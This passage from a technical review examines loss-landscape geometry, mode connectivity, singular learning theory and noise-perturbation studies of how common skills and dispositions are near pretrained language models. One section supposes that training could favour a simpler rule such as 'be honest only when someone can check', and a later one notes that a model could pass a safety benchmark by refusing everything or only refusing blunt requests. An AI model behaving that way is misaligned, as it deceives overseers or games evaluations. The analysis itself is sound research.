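| Clothing, fully connected | −0.37 | 63.9% | 88.2% |

With an exponent of −0.18, a thousand times as much data reduces the radius to about 28% of its original length. The fully connected digit network has about 235,000 parameters, so the volume shrinks by a factor of roughly $10^{129{,}000}$. The shrinkage was smaller for convolutional networks, whose design suits images. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a network's design suits the task, a small dataset already gives a loss landscape closer to the one that unlimited data would give.

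The spiral task and arithmetic modulo 97 didn't follow the pattern. Once the dataset was large enough, the regions that training found were sometimes smaller than those around networks trained on more data. There was also no clear power law. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions could together have more volume than one large region. The differences were also about as large as those between random seeds, so they may not mean much.

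Small regions are still not desirable in general. Mislabeled examples shrank the regions more than the same number of correctly labeled ones did, and even a poison set 3% as large as the training set usually had a noticeable effect. Fan and colleagues conclude that most small regions contain networks that generalize badly, but a few contain the best ones.

In experiments that kept the training data the same and changed only the training method, larger regions usually went with better accuracy. Smaller batches increased both region size and accuracy, and so did sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighborhood of the current weights instead of the loss at a single point. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that SAM improved accuracy, but by their measures it often made networks sharper. Whether flatter networks are more or less accurate can therefore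 depend on how researchers measure flatness.

In the arithmetic task, the volume also shrank as the networks improved. They showed *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalize. Extending training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose greatly and the volume fell steadily.

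*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move in seemingly the opposite direction. It derives formulas for the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ in small networks and treats grokking as a transition from a memorizing basin with a higher coefficient to a generalizing basin with a lower one. Both accounts could be right, because a region with a lower coefficient can still be smaller at the tolerance Fan and colleagues used.

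### Trading accuracy for simplicity

Singular learning theory gives a formula for when the Bayesian posterior prefers a simpler solution to a more accurate one. For a solution with average loss $L$ on $n$ training examples, the *free energy* is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

The posterior probability of the region around the solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the region's free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term of $F$ is the total loss on the data. The second term, $\lambda \log n$, comes from volume. With $n$ examples, settings whose average loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum become improbable. The volume of settings within that tolerance is about $(1/n)^\lambda$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$.

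The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the volume term only in proportion to $\log n$, so the more accurate solution always wins with enough data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, show that the crossover comes when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the accurate solution's loss is and $\Delta\lambda$ is how much higher its coefficient is. Suppose that the accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.002 and a coefficient higher by 100. The ratio on the right is then 50,000, and the crossover comes at about 670,000 examples.

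| Examples | Advantage from lower loss (nats) | Penalty from higher $\lambda$ (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 921 | $10^{391}$ to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1,151 | $10^{413}$ to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 670,000 | 1,340 | 1,341 | About even |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,382 | $10^{269}$ to 1 for the accurate solution |

The odds are extreme on both sides of the crossover, so a sampler that followed the posterior would switch quite abruptly from one solution to the other. The simpler solution's lead grows at first and is still larger at 100,000 examples than at 10,000.

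The formula leaves out slower-growing terms, including a constant that depends on how large each region is to begin with. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume these terms cancel between the two solutions, but they might not. Huang and colleagues measured a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude between good and bad regions, which is about 23,000 nats. If the simpler solution had an extra advantage of that size, the crossover here would move to about 12 million examples.

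### When few examples separate two rules

The difference in loss depends on how often the two solutions give different answers on the training data. For example, two rules might agree on 999 of every 1,000 examples, with the simpler rule's loss 2 nats higher on the remaining one. The average difference is then 0.002 nats, the figure used above, and the rules disagree on about 670 of the 670,000 examples needed to reach the crossover.

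If only one example in 100,000 separates the two rules, the crossover comes at about 92 million examples, of which about 920 separate them. The total has risen by a factor of more than 100, but the number that separate the rules has risen by less than half. By this formula, adding data that fits both rules doesn't help the more complex one. If none of the data separates them, the simpler rule's advantage keeps growing. If its coefficient is lower by 100, the odds in its favor reach $10^{600}$ to 1 after a million examples.

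Volume can therefore favor the wrong rule when the intended one is more complex and the data rarely show the difference. Fan and colleagues measured a similar case, in which 60 images weren't enough to rule out large regions of poor classifiers. Applying this to honesty or other values is an inference, because none of the experiments above measured the volume of a value. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support that inference with an argument rather than measurements.

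They imagine developers who train a model on thousands of pages of specifications, and they assume that the intended behavior fits the resulting data best. Following the specifications exactly could require many special rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. A rough strategy that complies on most training inputs might need fewer effective parameters. It would then have a slightly higher loss but a lower coefficient, like the simpler solution in the example, and training could settle on it even though the data contain no mistakes. They add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which gives up some accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

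The argument assumes that the intended behavior has the higher coefficient, which is uncertain in a pretrained model that already represents what people value. If the intended rule were simpler, the same formula would favor it, possibly even if some of the training data contained errors.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily follow the posterior. As evidence that the trade-off still matters in practice, they cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers had to work out a linear relationship from the examples in each prompt. During training they first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient. This is the order expected from the formula if training steps played the role of examples. But in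 this case the first, simpler solution generalized, while the later, more complex one memorized the relationships seen in training.

If the intended rule is the more complex one, developers can favor it by adding examples where it gives a different answer from the alternatives. If half of the examples in the calculation above did so, and the coefficients stayed the same, the crossover would come at about 650 examples in total. The formula is unreliable for so few examples, but adding such examples would clearly make the crossover come earlier. Choosing them is difficult because developers have to think of the wrong rule and know the right answer wherever the two rules differ. For example, the rule "be honest only when someone can check" differs from "be honest" only in cases that nobody can check, including the developers.

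## Can networks that behave differently lie in one connected low-loss region?

Networks that behave differently can lie in one connected low-loss region, even when each network is a single threshold unit with two inputs. Suppose again that the unit has to output 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when both are 1. A setting fits these examples if $b \le 0$ and $w_1+w_2+b>0$. Each condition restricts the settings to one side of a plane, so the settings that meet both form a single wedge. A straight line between any two points in the wedge stays inside it.

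The unit's behavior can still change along such a line. With $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$ and $b=-0.6$, it copies the first input, and with $w_1=0$, $w_2=1$ and the same $b$, it copies the second. The training error is zero along the whole line between these settings, but the unit computes AND in the middle fifth.

In networks with several layers, low-loss regions have much more complicated shapes. Researchers use *mode* to mean a solution found by training, and *mode connectivity* to mean the existence of a low-loss path between two modes.

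### Curved paths and larger regions

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. They first tested points on the straight line between the two networks, each a weighted average of the networks' parameters. In the middle of the line, test error on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, rose to 90% for one architecture, no better than guessing, and to 80% and 66% for two others.

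They then looked for a curve. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ now stand for the full parameter lists of the two networks, one type of curve is

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\theta$ is a third list of parameters that determines how the curve bends. The search keeps both networks fixed, repeatedly picks a random $t$, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss at that point. Training loss and test error stayed almost constant along the resulting curves. Two straight segments with a single corner worked as well.

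The networks along a low-loss path don't all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along. This reduced errors as much as combining the two endpoints did, so the network partway along must make different mistakes from that first endpoint.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) found similar paths with a method from chemistry that treats the path as a chain of points and moves each one sideways toward lower loss. The study used ten networks per architecture, and for the more modern architectures any two networks shared at most 70% of their misclassified images. Training loss was essentially flat along the paths, while test error rose slightly. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that all settings with loss below some low threshold form one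 connected region.

This would be a problem for the basin version of the volume hypothesis, in which training reaches each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to its volume. If there is only one region, the hypothesis does not predict which kind of network training will produce.

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, connected trained networks with shapes built from triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of paths. Each shape had the trained networks as corners, plus extra corners that they trained to keep the average loss low while making the shape as large as possible. One such shape joined seven trained networks through nine extra corners. Between two networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found low-loss shapes with at least ten dimensions. All 25 networks they sampled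 from each shape had over 98% training accuracy.

Ten dimensions is only a lower bound, but this type of network has around 15 million parameters. A ten-dimensional shape has no volume in a space with that many dimensions, just as a flat sheet has no volume in three-dimensional space. Connectivity therefore gives very little information about how much of parameter space a behavior occupies.

### Straight paths and early training

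Straight paths do exist between networks that share enough of their training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each with the data in a different random order. They then measured the *error barrier* between the finished networks $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big)$$

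where $E$ is the error rate. They counted barriers below two percentage points as zero.

When the copies were made before any training, the error at points between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small digit classifier. This barrier disappeared if the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Having less time to drift apart after the split doesn't explain this, because giving the copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference for the two networks tested this way.

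### Reordering the hidden units

Some barriers exist only because two networks have the same units in a different order. For example, two networks can each compute the absolute value of a number $x$ using two ReLUs. In network A, the first unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output is their sum. Network B reverses the order of the units. Halfway between A and B, both incoming weights average to zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If we swap B's units, along with their weights, B becomes identical to A and the barrier disappears.

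*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced ways to align much larger networks. The fastest looks for the order of B's units that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. It reorders the units one layer at a time, holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing improves, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Aligning the units removed the barrier between independently trained digit classifiers. On CIFAR-10 it removed the barrier between ResNets only if they were much wider than usual, and on ImageNet it reduced the barrier by 67%.

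These results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that, after suitable reordering of neurons, most networks found by SGD lie in one region where straight lines between them have no loss barrier. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this from a weaker property, in which any two networks can be connected this way but each pair may need its own reordering. The weaker property doesn't guarantee that all the networks can be brought into one such region together.

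The conjecture is limited to SGD because it doesn't hold for all low-loss solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed some that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight line, so the connections they found depend on how the networks were trained. The conjecture is also nearly impossible to disprove for wide networks, because there are too many orderings to check.

For networks without activation functions whose weight matrices are invertible, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that any two zero-loss solutions can be connected by a path, possibly curved, after reordering the hidden units. The solutions can form separate pieces because a determinant can't change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix is no longer invertible. Swapping two units flips the determinant's sign, which moves a network from one piece to another.

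### How much the reorderings add to volume

A layer of $h$ units has $h!$ possible orders. Stirling's formula gives

$$\ln h! \approx h\ln h - h + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi h)$$

A hidden layer of 4,096 units can be reordered in 4,096! ways without changing what the network computes. That is around $10^{13{,}020}$ equivalent orderings, with a natural log of about 29,979, or 43,250 bits. Ainsworth and colleagues count $10^{55{,}109}$ such orderings across all the layers of ResNet-50.

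The initialization measure treats all the units in a layer alike, so the region around each reordered copy has the same probability. If a local volume covers just one copy and the copies' regions don't overlap, the behavior's total volume is at least $10^{13{,}020}$ times as large. But another behavior in the same architecture gets the same factor, so the ratio of their total volumes is $h!\,V_1/(h!\,V_2) = V_1/V_2$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the local volumes.

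The cancellation is inexact when some units are idle. Suppose one behavior uses all 4,096 units, while another uses 2,048 and the rest have no effect on the output. Swapping idle units keeps the second network in its low-loss region, so that region already contains $2{,}048!$, or about $10^{5{,}894}$, of the possible orderings of the units. The region has fewer separate copies by the same factor, so comparing local volumes would overstate the second behavior's total volume relative to the first.

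Two dispositions added to the same pretrained model probably use almost the same units, so the error should be far smaller, but even a small error can matter. If a network already has 2,048 idle units, one more changes the number of copies by a factor of 2,049, or 11 bits, which is more than the 10 bits needed to specify a one-in-a-thousand disposition.

### Barriers between different strategies

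Language models with different dispositions can share all of their pretraining. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that straight low-loss paths don't always connect text classifiers that share their pretraining, though the results from Frankle and colleagues might suggest that they would.

Juneja and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT on the task that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies again differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They measured the loss at ten equal steps along the line between each pair of copies, and grouped copies that had low loss barriers between them.

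The copies formed two groups, with 12 in the smaller one. On ordinary test questions, the groups' average accuracies were nearly equal, at 84.4% and 83.9%. But on questions where the two sentences use the same words and the second doesn't follow from the first, such as "The lawyer paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the lawyer", the larger group got 30.1% right and the smaller group 9.6%. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for aligning units didn't help, because it left them in their original order.

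Shared words misled even the larger group about 70% of the time, so the difference between the groups is more a matter of degree than the word "strategy" suggests. The larger group also wasn't better at everything, since copies that did well on questions designed to catch a different shortcut, based on sentence structure, tended to be in the smaller group.

Juneja and colleagues also connected copies from different groups with curved paths. Loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant along these paths, but loss on the shared-word questions peaked partway along. Someone monitoring only the ordinary loss would therefore not see that the model was relying more heavily on the shortcut.

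The grouping was less informative in other experiments. Among 100 models trained to recognize duplicate questions, the two groups averaged 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1 on a set of trick questions. RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. Training BERT's final layer by itself before training the rest of the network removed most of the grouping. A barrier may therefore be a useful clue about how a model generalizes, but it isn't a reliable test.

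In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to use different strategies. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class, and trained some networks with the boxes and others without. Networks trained with boxes relied on them, while the others ignored them. Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds of network, but straight ones didn't, even after the researchers aligned the networks' units.

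"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons, the networks must rely on different features of the input. But networks that rely on different features can still be joined by such a path. In the threshold unit, for example, a straight low-loss path joins a setting that copies the first input to one that copies the second.

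Lubana and colleagues used the conjecture to develop a way to change a network's strategy. They started with networks trained on a set of images, 60% of which contained boxes, and trained them further on 2,500 images without boxes. In some runs they added two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the new network and the original, and the other makes the network's internal representations of images with and without boxes more alike. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

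| Further training | No box | Correct box | Box in random position | Box kept, image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| With the two added terms | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary further training, the network still followed the box whenever there was one. Both networks did about equally well on images without boxes, so accuracy on those images didn't reveal this. The added terms removed the dependence almost completely here, but on a harder dataset with 100 classes and boxes in 90% of the original training images, the network trained with them still followed the box in 46% of the images that had been replaced. Both added terms were important, so the barrier alone doesn't explain the improvement.

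These experiments involve only shortcuts in small classifiers, but they show that networks along a path of low training loss can behave very differently on other inputs.

### What a local volume leaves out

Local volume covers only the part of a region that straight lines from a starting point can reach without leaving the region, so it can miss most of a curved one. Suppose a low-loss region is a flat ring with an inner radius of 1 and an outer radius of 1.01. Straight lines from a point midway between the two edges reach less than 8% of the ring's area before leaving it. If all the networks in the ring had the same disposition, the local volume would miss over 92% of the disposition's volume, even before counting reordered copies.

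If the disposition appeared only in networks on the far side of the ring, the local measurement would miss it. Repeating the measurement from other trained networks would help only if training reached that side.

Test loss can change a great deal across a connected region, which Fan and colleagues see as a reason to prefer local volume. That makes sense for comparing individual networks, but the conditional share of a disposition depends on the whole set of networks that fit the training data, including the parts where behavior has changed.

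## How common are skills and dispositions near a pretrained language model?

Drawing random weights until a working language model appears is infeasible, but researchers can change a pretrained model's weights slightly at random and count how often a behavior appears or survives. These counts cover only the neighborhood of one model, so they don't measure a behavior's total volume in parameter space. They are still the most direct evidence on whether skills are more common than dispositions, because pretrained language models have both.

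### Random changes that improve a score

Gan and Isola measured solution density (the share of random weight changes that raise a task score by at least a chosen margin) in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They created up to 1,000 altered copies of each model by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight. They tested the copies on tasks such as GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target).

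Density rose with model size at every margin tested. With a margin of zero, which counts any copy that at least matches the original, density rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

Even if the noise had no effect, roughly half of the copies would still score at or above the original by chance, because the models chose each word partly at random. So a density of 64% doesn't mean that most random changes make a model better. The rise from 0% to 64% may be mostly because large models tolerate this amount of noise and small ones don't. However, the share of copies that gained at least five percentage points also rose with model size, which tolerance alone wouldn't explain.

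Gan and Isola also wanted to know whether the improved copies were better at everything. They tested 500 copies of each model on seven tasks in math, programming, story writing and chemistry, ranked the copies on each task, and calculated

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \text{average correlation between the rankings on two tasks}$$

This number is 0 if the same copies rank highest on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. The number rose with model size. Copies that improved most on one task often got worse at others, so Gan and Isola describe them as specialists. But random rankings would also give a value near 1, so a high value doesn't show that the copies really are specialists.

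Better evidence comes from choosing copies on one set of questions and testing them on another. Gan and Isola made 5,000 copies, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training questions, and took the most common answer among those 50 on new questions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. Using only the best copy raised it less.

Some of the improvement was only in formatting. Under a strict scoring rule, which accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, the 50 copies together gained credit on 31.3% of the questions. The original model had already found the right number for 19.0% of the questions but had written it in the wrong format, and it had got the other 12.3% wrong.

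To see where the variety comes from, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then tested it on a straight line. Without pretraining, noise barely changed its predictions. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the predictions were nearly perfect and noise couldn't improve them. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and steps, noise produced many different continuations, and some fitted the test line well. Language models learn from text by people with many personalities, so a similar effect might put a variety of dispositions near a pretrained model. Gan and Isola mention personalities as a possibility but didn't test any.

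### Similar gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then looked for the smallest change that produced them. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, choosing 50 noisy copies and letting them vote raised accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single component of the model's first layer was enough to get at least 85% of this gain.

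Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's logits, the scores it gives every token in its vocabulary at each step. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. For each copy of the model, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit at every step, which slightly changed how likely each token was to be chosen. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, choosing and combining these copies raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of copies with noisy weights reached 74.7%.

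With 5,000 copies each, the two methods had statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did better in three of the other six.

The methods give similar results because a small change in the weights has nearly the same effect as a shift in the token scores. If $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$ and $\epsilon$ is random noise, then

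$$\ell_{\theta+\sigma\epsilon}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + \sigma J(x)\,\epsilon$$

where $J(x)$ is a table of how strongly each score responds to each weight. At Gan and Isola's noise level of 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in which token had the highest score. At 0.006 it predicted only 25.3%.

Voting also explains a lot of the improvement. Dufour and colleagues sampled the unchanged OLMo model repeatedly and took the most common answer, which gave 77.7% accuracy on MATH-500. Choosing good copies mattered more in weaker models, but a better score didn't always mean more skill. On a task of classifying chemical reactions, voting among answers from the unchanged Qwen2.5-1.5B never got above 6.9%, while selected noisy copies reached 24.9%. Those copies named the most common type of reaction on 76% of the questions, and always naming it would have scored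 31.9%.

These experiments mostly concern the combined answers of 50 copies, so they don't overturn the density measurements for single copies. Dufour and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be useful structure in the surrounding weights. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion. But their results suggest a more modest interpretation of a high density, which is that the pretrained model already has the skill and many small changes to the probabilities it assigns to words make it use that skill more reliably on a particular test.

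### How far a model can move before it loses a behavior

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how much parameter noise a model can take before it loses a behavior. They used instruction-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They moved each model's parameters in a random direction and repeatedly tested general knowledge, math, coding and safety along the way. They scored safety as the share of responses judged safe on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

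Each score stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed. The part of parameter space within that distance is the behavior's *stability region*. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise of 0.001 per weight left all four scores almost unchanged. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005, and zero at 0.006.

In Mistral, the stability region for safety was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. In Llama and Qwen, the two regions were about equally wide, and the region for coding was narrower. Coding was therefore easier to lose than refusal in those two model families, so dispositions don't always have smaller regions than skills.

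The stability regions also grew with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear stability region, while the 32-billion-parameter model's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. This supports the idea that tolerance to noise explains part of the rise in solution density. Gan and Isola tested the same model family with noise of 0.001, which is well within the stable range for the 7-billion-parameter model but not for the smallest one.

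In a space with 7 billion dimensions, even a difference in width too small to see in a plot of test scores changes the volume enormously. The similar widths of safety and general knowledge are therefore very weak evidence about which has more volume.

The sharp edges also depend on how the tests are scored. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so a gradual change in the model affects the score only when it flips an answer from one to the other. When Chen and colleagues used a test based on the probabilities the model gives to answers, performance declined smoothly. Even inside the stability region, the models often worded their answers differently but still got them right.

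Each plot followed a single random direction, but other random directions gave almost identical results. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-7B with 100,000 samples, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left the safety score unchanged. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the noise level, so it is unclear how far from the original weights this holds. Rare directions are far more harmful than typical ones, and a short step in a direction chosen to do damage can destroy all of a model's abilities.

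### Nine behaviors in 18 models

Gröger and colleagues compared more kinds of behavior in 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Four of their nine behaviors are traits of every reply: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points. Three apply a simple rule to the input: copy it, return its last word, or echo it if a condition holds. The other two require the model to learn an arbitrary table. One is a cipher for the input's first letter, and the other looks up a word that goes with that letter.

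They kept the weights fixed and trained a *shift*, a list of numbers for each layer that they add to the model's internal signals in the same way for every input. They then lengthened or shortened the shift and rotated it toward random directions to see how much of the behavior remained. They therefore measured the sizes of regions of shifts, not volumes in parameter space.

Across all nine behaviors, multiplying the shift by anything from 0.61 to 1.86, or rotating it by up to 50°, preserved at least half of the gain from training. Multiplying it by 0.80 to 1.34, or rotating it by up to 34°, preserved at least 90%. The regions for traits were narrower. Rotating the shift by 44° halved the gain for a typical trait, compared with 58° for the other five behaviors. French, pirate and grumpy critic had the narrowest regions, while the region for bullet points was wide.

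Separate training runs for the same behavior, started from different random seeds, seem to end up in one connected region. On the straight line between two of the resulting shifts, the lowest-scoring point tested kept a median of 99% of the gain.

Even a wide region of shifts would be almost impossible to hit by chance. To keep half the gain in a trait, a shift must extend at least 70% of the trained shift's length in the trained direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a shift has 43,008 numbers, and a random one of the same length typically extends only about 0.5% of its length in any given direction. But noise in the weights doesn't produce completely random shifts, because its effects pass through the trained network. On GSM8K, noisy copies that improved had internal signals that moved partly in the direction that training moves them.

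Gröger and colleagues repeated Gan and Isola's search to test how often noise produces each behavior. They made 300 noisy copies of each model at each of several noise levels, tested them on 32 examples, and tested the best 20 again on 64 new ones. They called a copy an *expert* if it still wrote fluently and scored at least 0.10 higher than the original model on the new examples. They found experts on GSM8K for 12 of the 18 models, but experts on the nine behaviors for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behavior.

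| Behavior | How they scored it | Score after training a shift | Models with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Word overlap with a sample answer | 0.43 | 0 of 18 |
| Pirate | Word overlap with a sample answer | 0.29 | 0 of 18 |
| Grumpy critic | Word overlap with a sample answer | 0.19 | 0 of 18 |
| Bullet points | Format check | 0.89 | 4 of 18 |
| Copy | Exact match | 0.99 | 3 of 18 |
| Last word | Exact match | 0.85 | 0 of 18 |
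| Conditional echo | Exact match | 0.78 | 5 of 18 |
| Cipher | Exact match | 0.80 | 0 of 18 |
| Lookup | Exact match | 0.86 | 0 of 18 |

*For the four traits, the score is the gain over the original model.*

Behaviors with wider regions were more likely to have an expert. Gröger and colleagues sorted the combinations by region size and found experts in none of the narrowest quarter and 17% of the widest quarter. The three narrowest behaviors had no expert in any model.

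But this doesn't show a clear difference between traits and the other behaviors. Last word, cipher and lookup had no experts either, although their regions were wider. Overall, the search succeeded in 4 of 72 combinations for traits (6%) and 8 of 90 for the other behaviors (9%).

The scoring may also make some traits look rarer than they are. Gröger and colleagues scored only French, pirate and grumpy critic by word overlap, so a good French reply could lose points for using different words from the sample. Even the trained shift raised the grumpy critic score by only 0.19. A noisy copy had to achieve more than half of that gain to count as a grumpy critic expert, but only about an eighth or less of the trained gain for any behavior scored by a format check or exact match.

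Another of their measurements, on 12 kinds of instruction from IFEval, avoids this problem. IFEval is a benchmark in which a program checks whether a model has followed instructions about matters such as format. A rotation of 59° halved the gain, about the same angle as for the five non-trait behaviors. But at least 90% of the gain remained only up to 16°, compared with 31° for the traits. Which behavior has the wider region can therefore depend on how much of the behavior has to remain.

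### What an unsuccessful search can rule out

If a fraction $p$ of noisy copies have some behavior, the probability that $n$ independent copies all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. After a search with no successes, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is no larger than the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Copies tested without success | Upper limit on the fraction | Minimum cost in bits |
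|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 8.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.060% | 10.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 18.3 |

If one copy in a thousand has a behavior, a search of 1,000 copies will miss it 37% of the time. The search would almost certainly miss it if the fraction were one in a billion or one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. If a search finds neither of two behaviors, it can't show which is more common.

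The limit also assumes that the test detects every copy with the behavior. Gröger and colleagues retested only the 20 copies that did best on 32 examples, so they could have missed some weak experts. The limit applies only to the model and noise level used in the search.

### Keeping a behavior and acquiring it

Chen and colleagues measured whether models keep a behavior under noise, while the other searches measured whether noise can improve or produce one. These measurements can give opposite results for the same behavior. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests whenever one weight is above zero. If that weight is 0.005, all but about 3 in 10 million copies still refuse after noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is added. If it is −0.005, the same noise makes only about 3 in 10 million copies start refusing. In both cases, refusal takes up exactly half of parameter space under a Gaussian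 initialization measure centered on zero.

Chen and colleagues calculated that the training that turned Qwen2.5-7B into an assistant moved it a straight-line distance of about 26 in parameter space. Adding noise of 0.001 per weight moves the model about 84, more than three times as far, without noticeably affecting its scores.

Random noise can move the model this far without undoing the training because almost none of the movement is in the direction that would undo it. In any single direction, the noise typically moves the model by about 0.001, which is 1/26,000 of the distance needed to undo the training. By the same calculation, adding noise to the pretrained model would essentially never reproduce the change that training made. Other changes might produce the same assistant, so this doesn't show how rare assistants are near the pretrained model. But it does explain how a behavior can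 survive almost any random change and still be extremely hard to find by random changes.

Training is much better than random search at finding these behaviors. In four of the models, Gröger and colleagues trained shifts for the traits on eight examples each, and these shifts achieved on average 59% of the gain from 80 examples. Random search found no expert for three of the four traits in any of the 18 models, so a behavior can be easy to train even if random search never finds it.

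### Are skills more common than dispositions?

The studies give different answers depending on what they measure.

| Study | What it measured | Skills compared with dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and Isola | Improving a score by changing weights | Tested only skills |
| Dufour and colleagues | Improving a score by changing outputs | Tested only skills |
| Chen and colleagues | Keeping a score | Safety matched general knowledge in two model families and was narrower in one |
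| Gröger and colleagues, shifts | Keeping a learned behavior | Traits were narrower than the other behaviors |
| Gröger and colleagues, random search | Improving or acquiring a behavior | Experts were far more common for math than for traits, but about as rare for the other behaviors |

The strongest evidence that skills are more common than dispositions is that 12 of 18 models had experts for GSM8K, while none had experts for personas such as the pirate. But the models could already solve many GSM8K problems, so a noisy copy only had to solve somewhat more of them. The models didn't normally talk like pirates, so a copy had to start doing something new. A fairer comparison would use a skill and a disposition that the model shows equally often at the start. For example, researchers could take a model that solves half of a set of problems and answers in French half the time, and count how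 often noise raises each rate by the same amount.

The cipher and the lookup table are also evidence against a simple division between skills and dispositions. Both are skills, but they depend on arbitrary information that the models hadn't learned, and the search never found either. As the discussion of simplicity bias suggested, how common a behavior is may depend on how much it adds to what the model already represents, and a skill can add more than a disposition.

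None of these studies measured how common honesty or any other value is. In another experiment, Gröger and colleagues trained 14 models to show 75 behaviors, including sycophancy, defined as fawning and excessive flattery. But they used the results to compare the models, and their random search covered only the original nine behaviors.

A score on AdvBench doesn't measure a value either. A model would get full marks if it refused every request, including harmless ones, or if it recognized and refused the bluntly worded test questions but helped with the same requests when they were worded more subtly. A model that avoided causing harm would also have to behave well in situations the test leaves out, so the stability region for that value can be no larger than the region where the model gets full marks on AdvBench, and could be far smaller.

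## Does fine-tuning favor a broad disposition over a narrow one?

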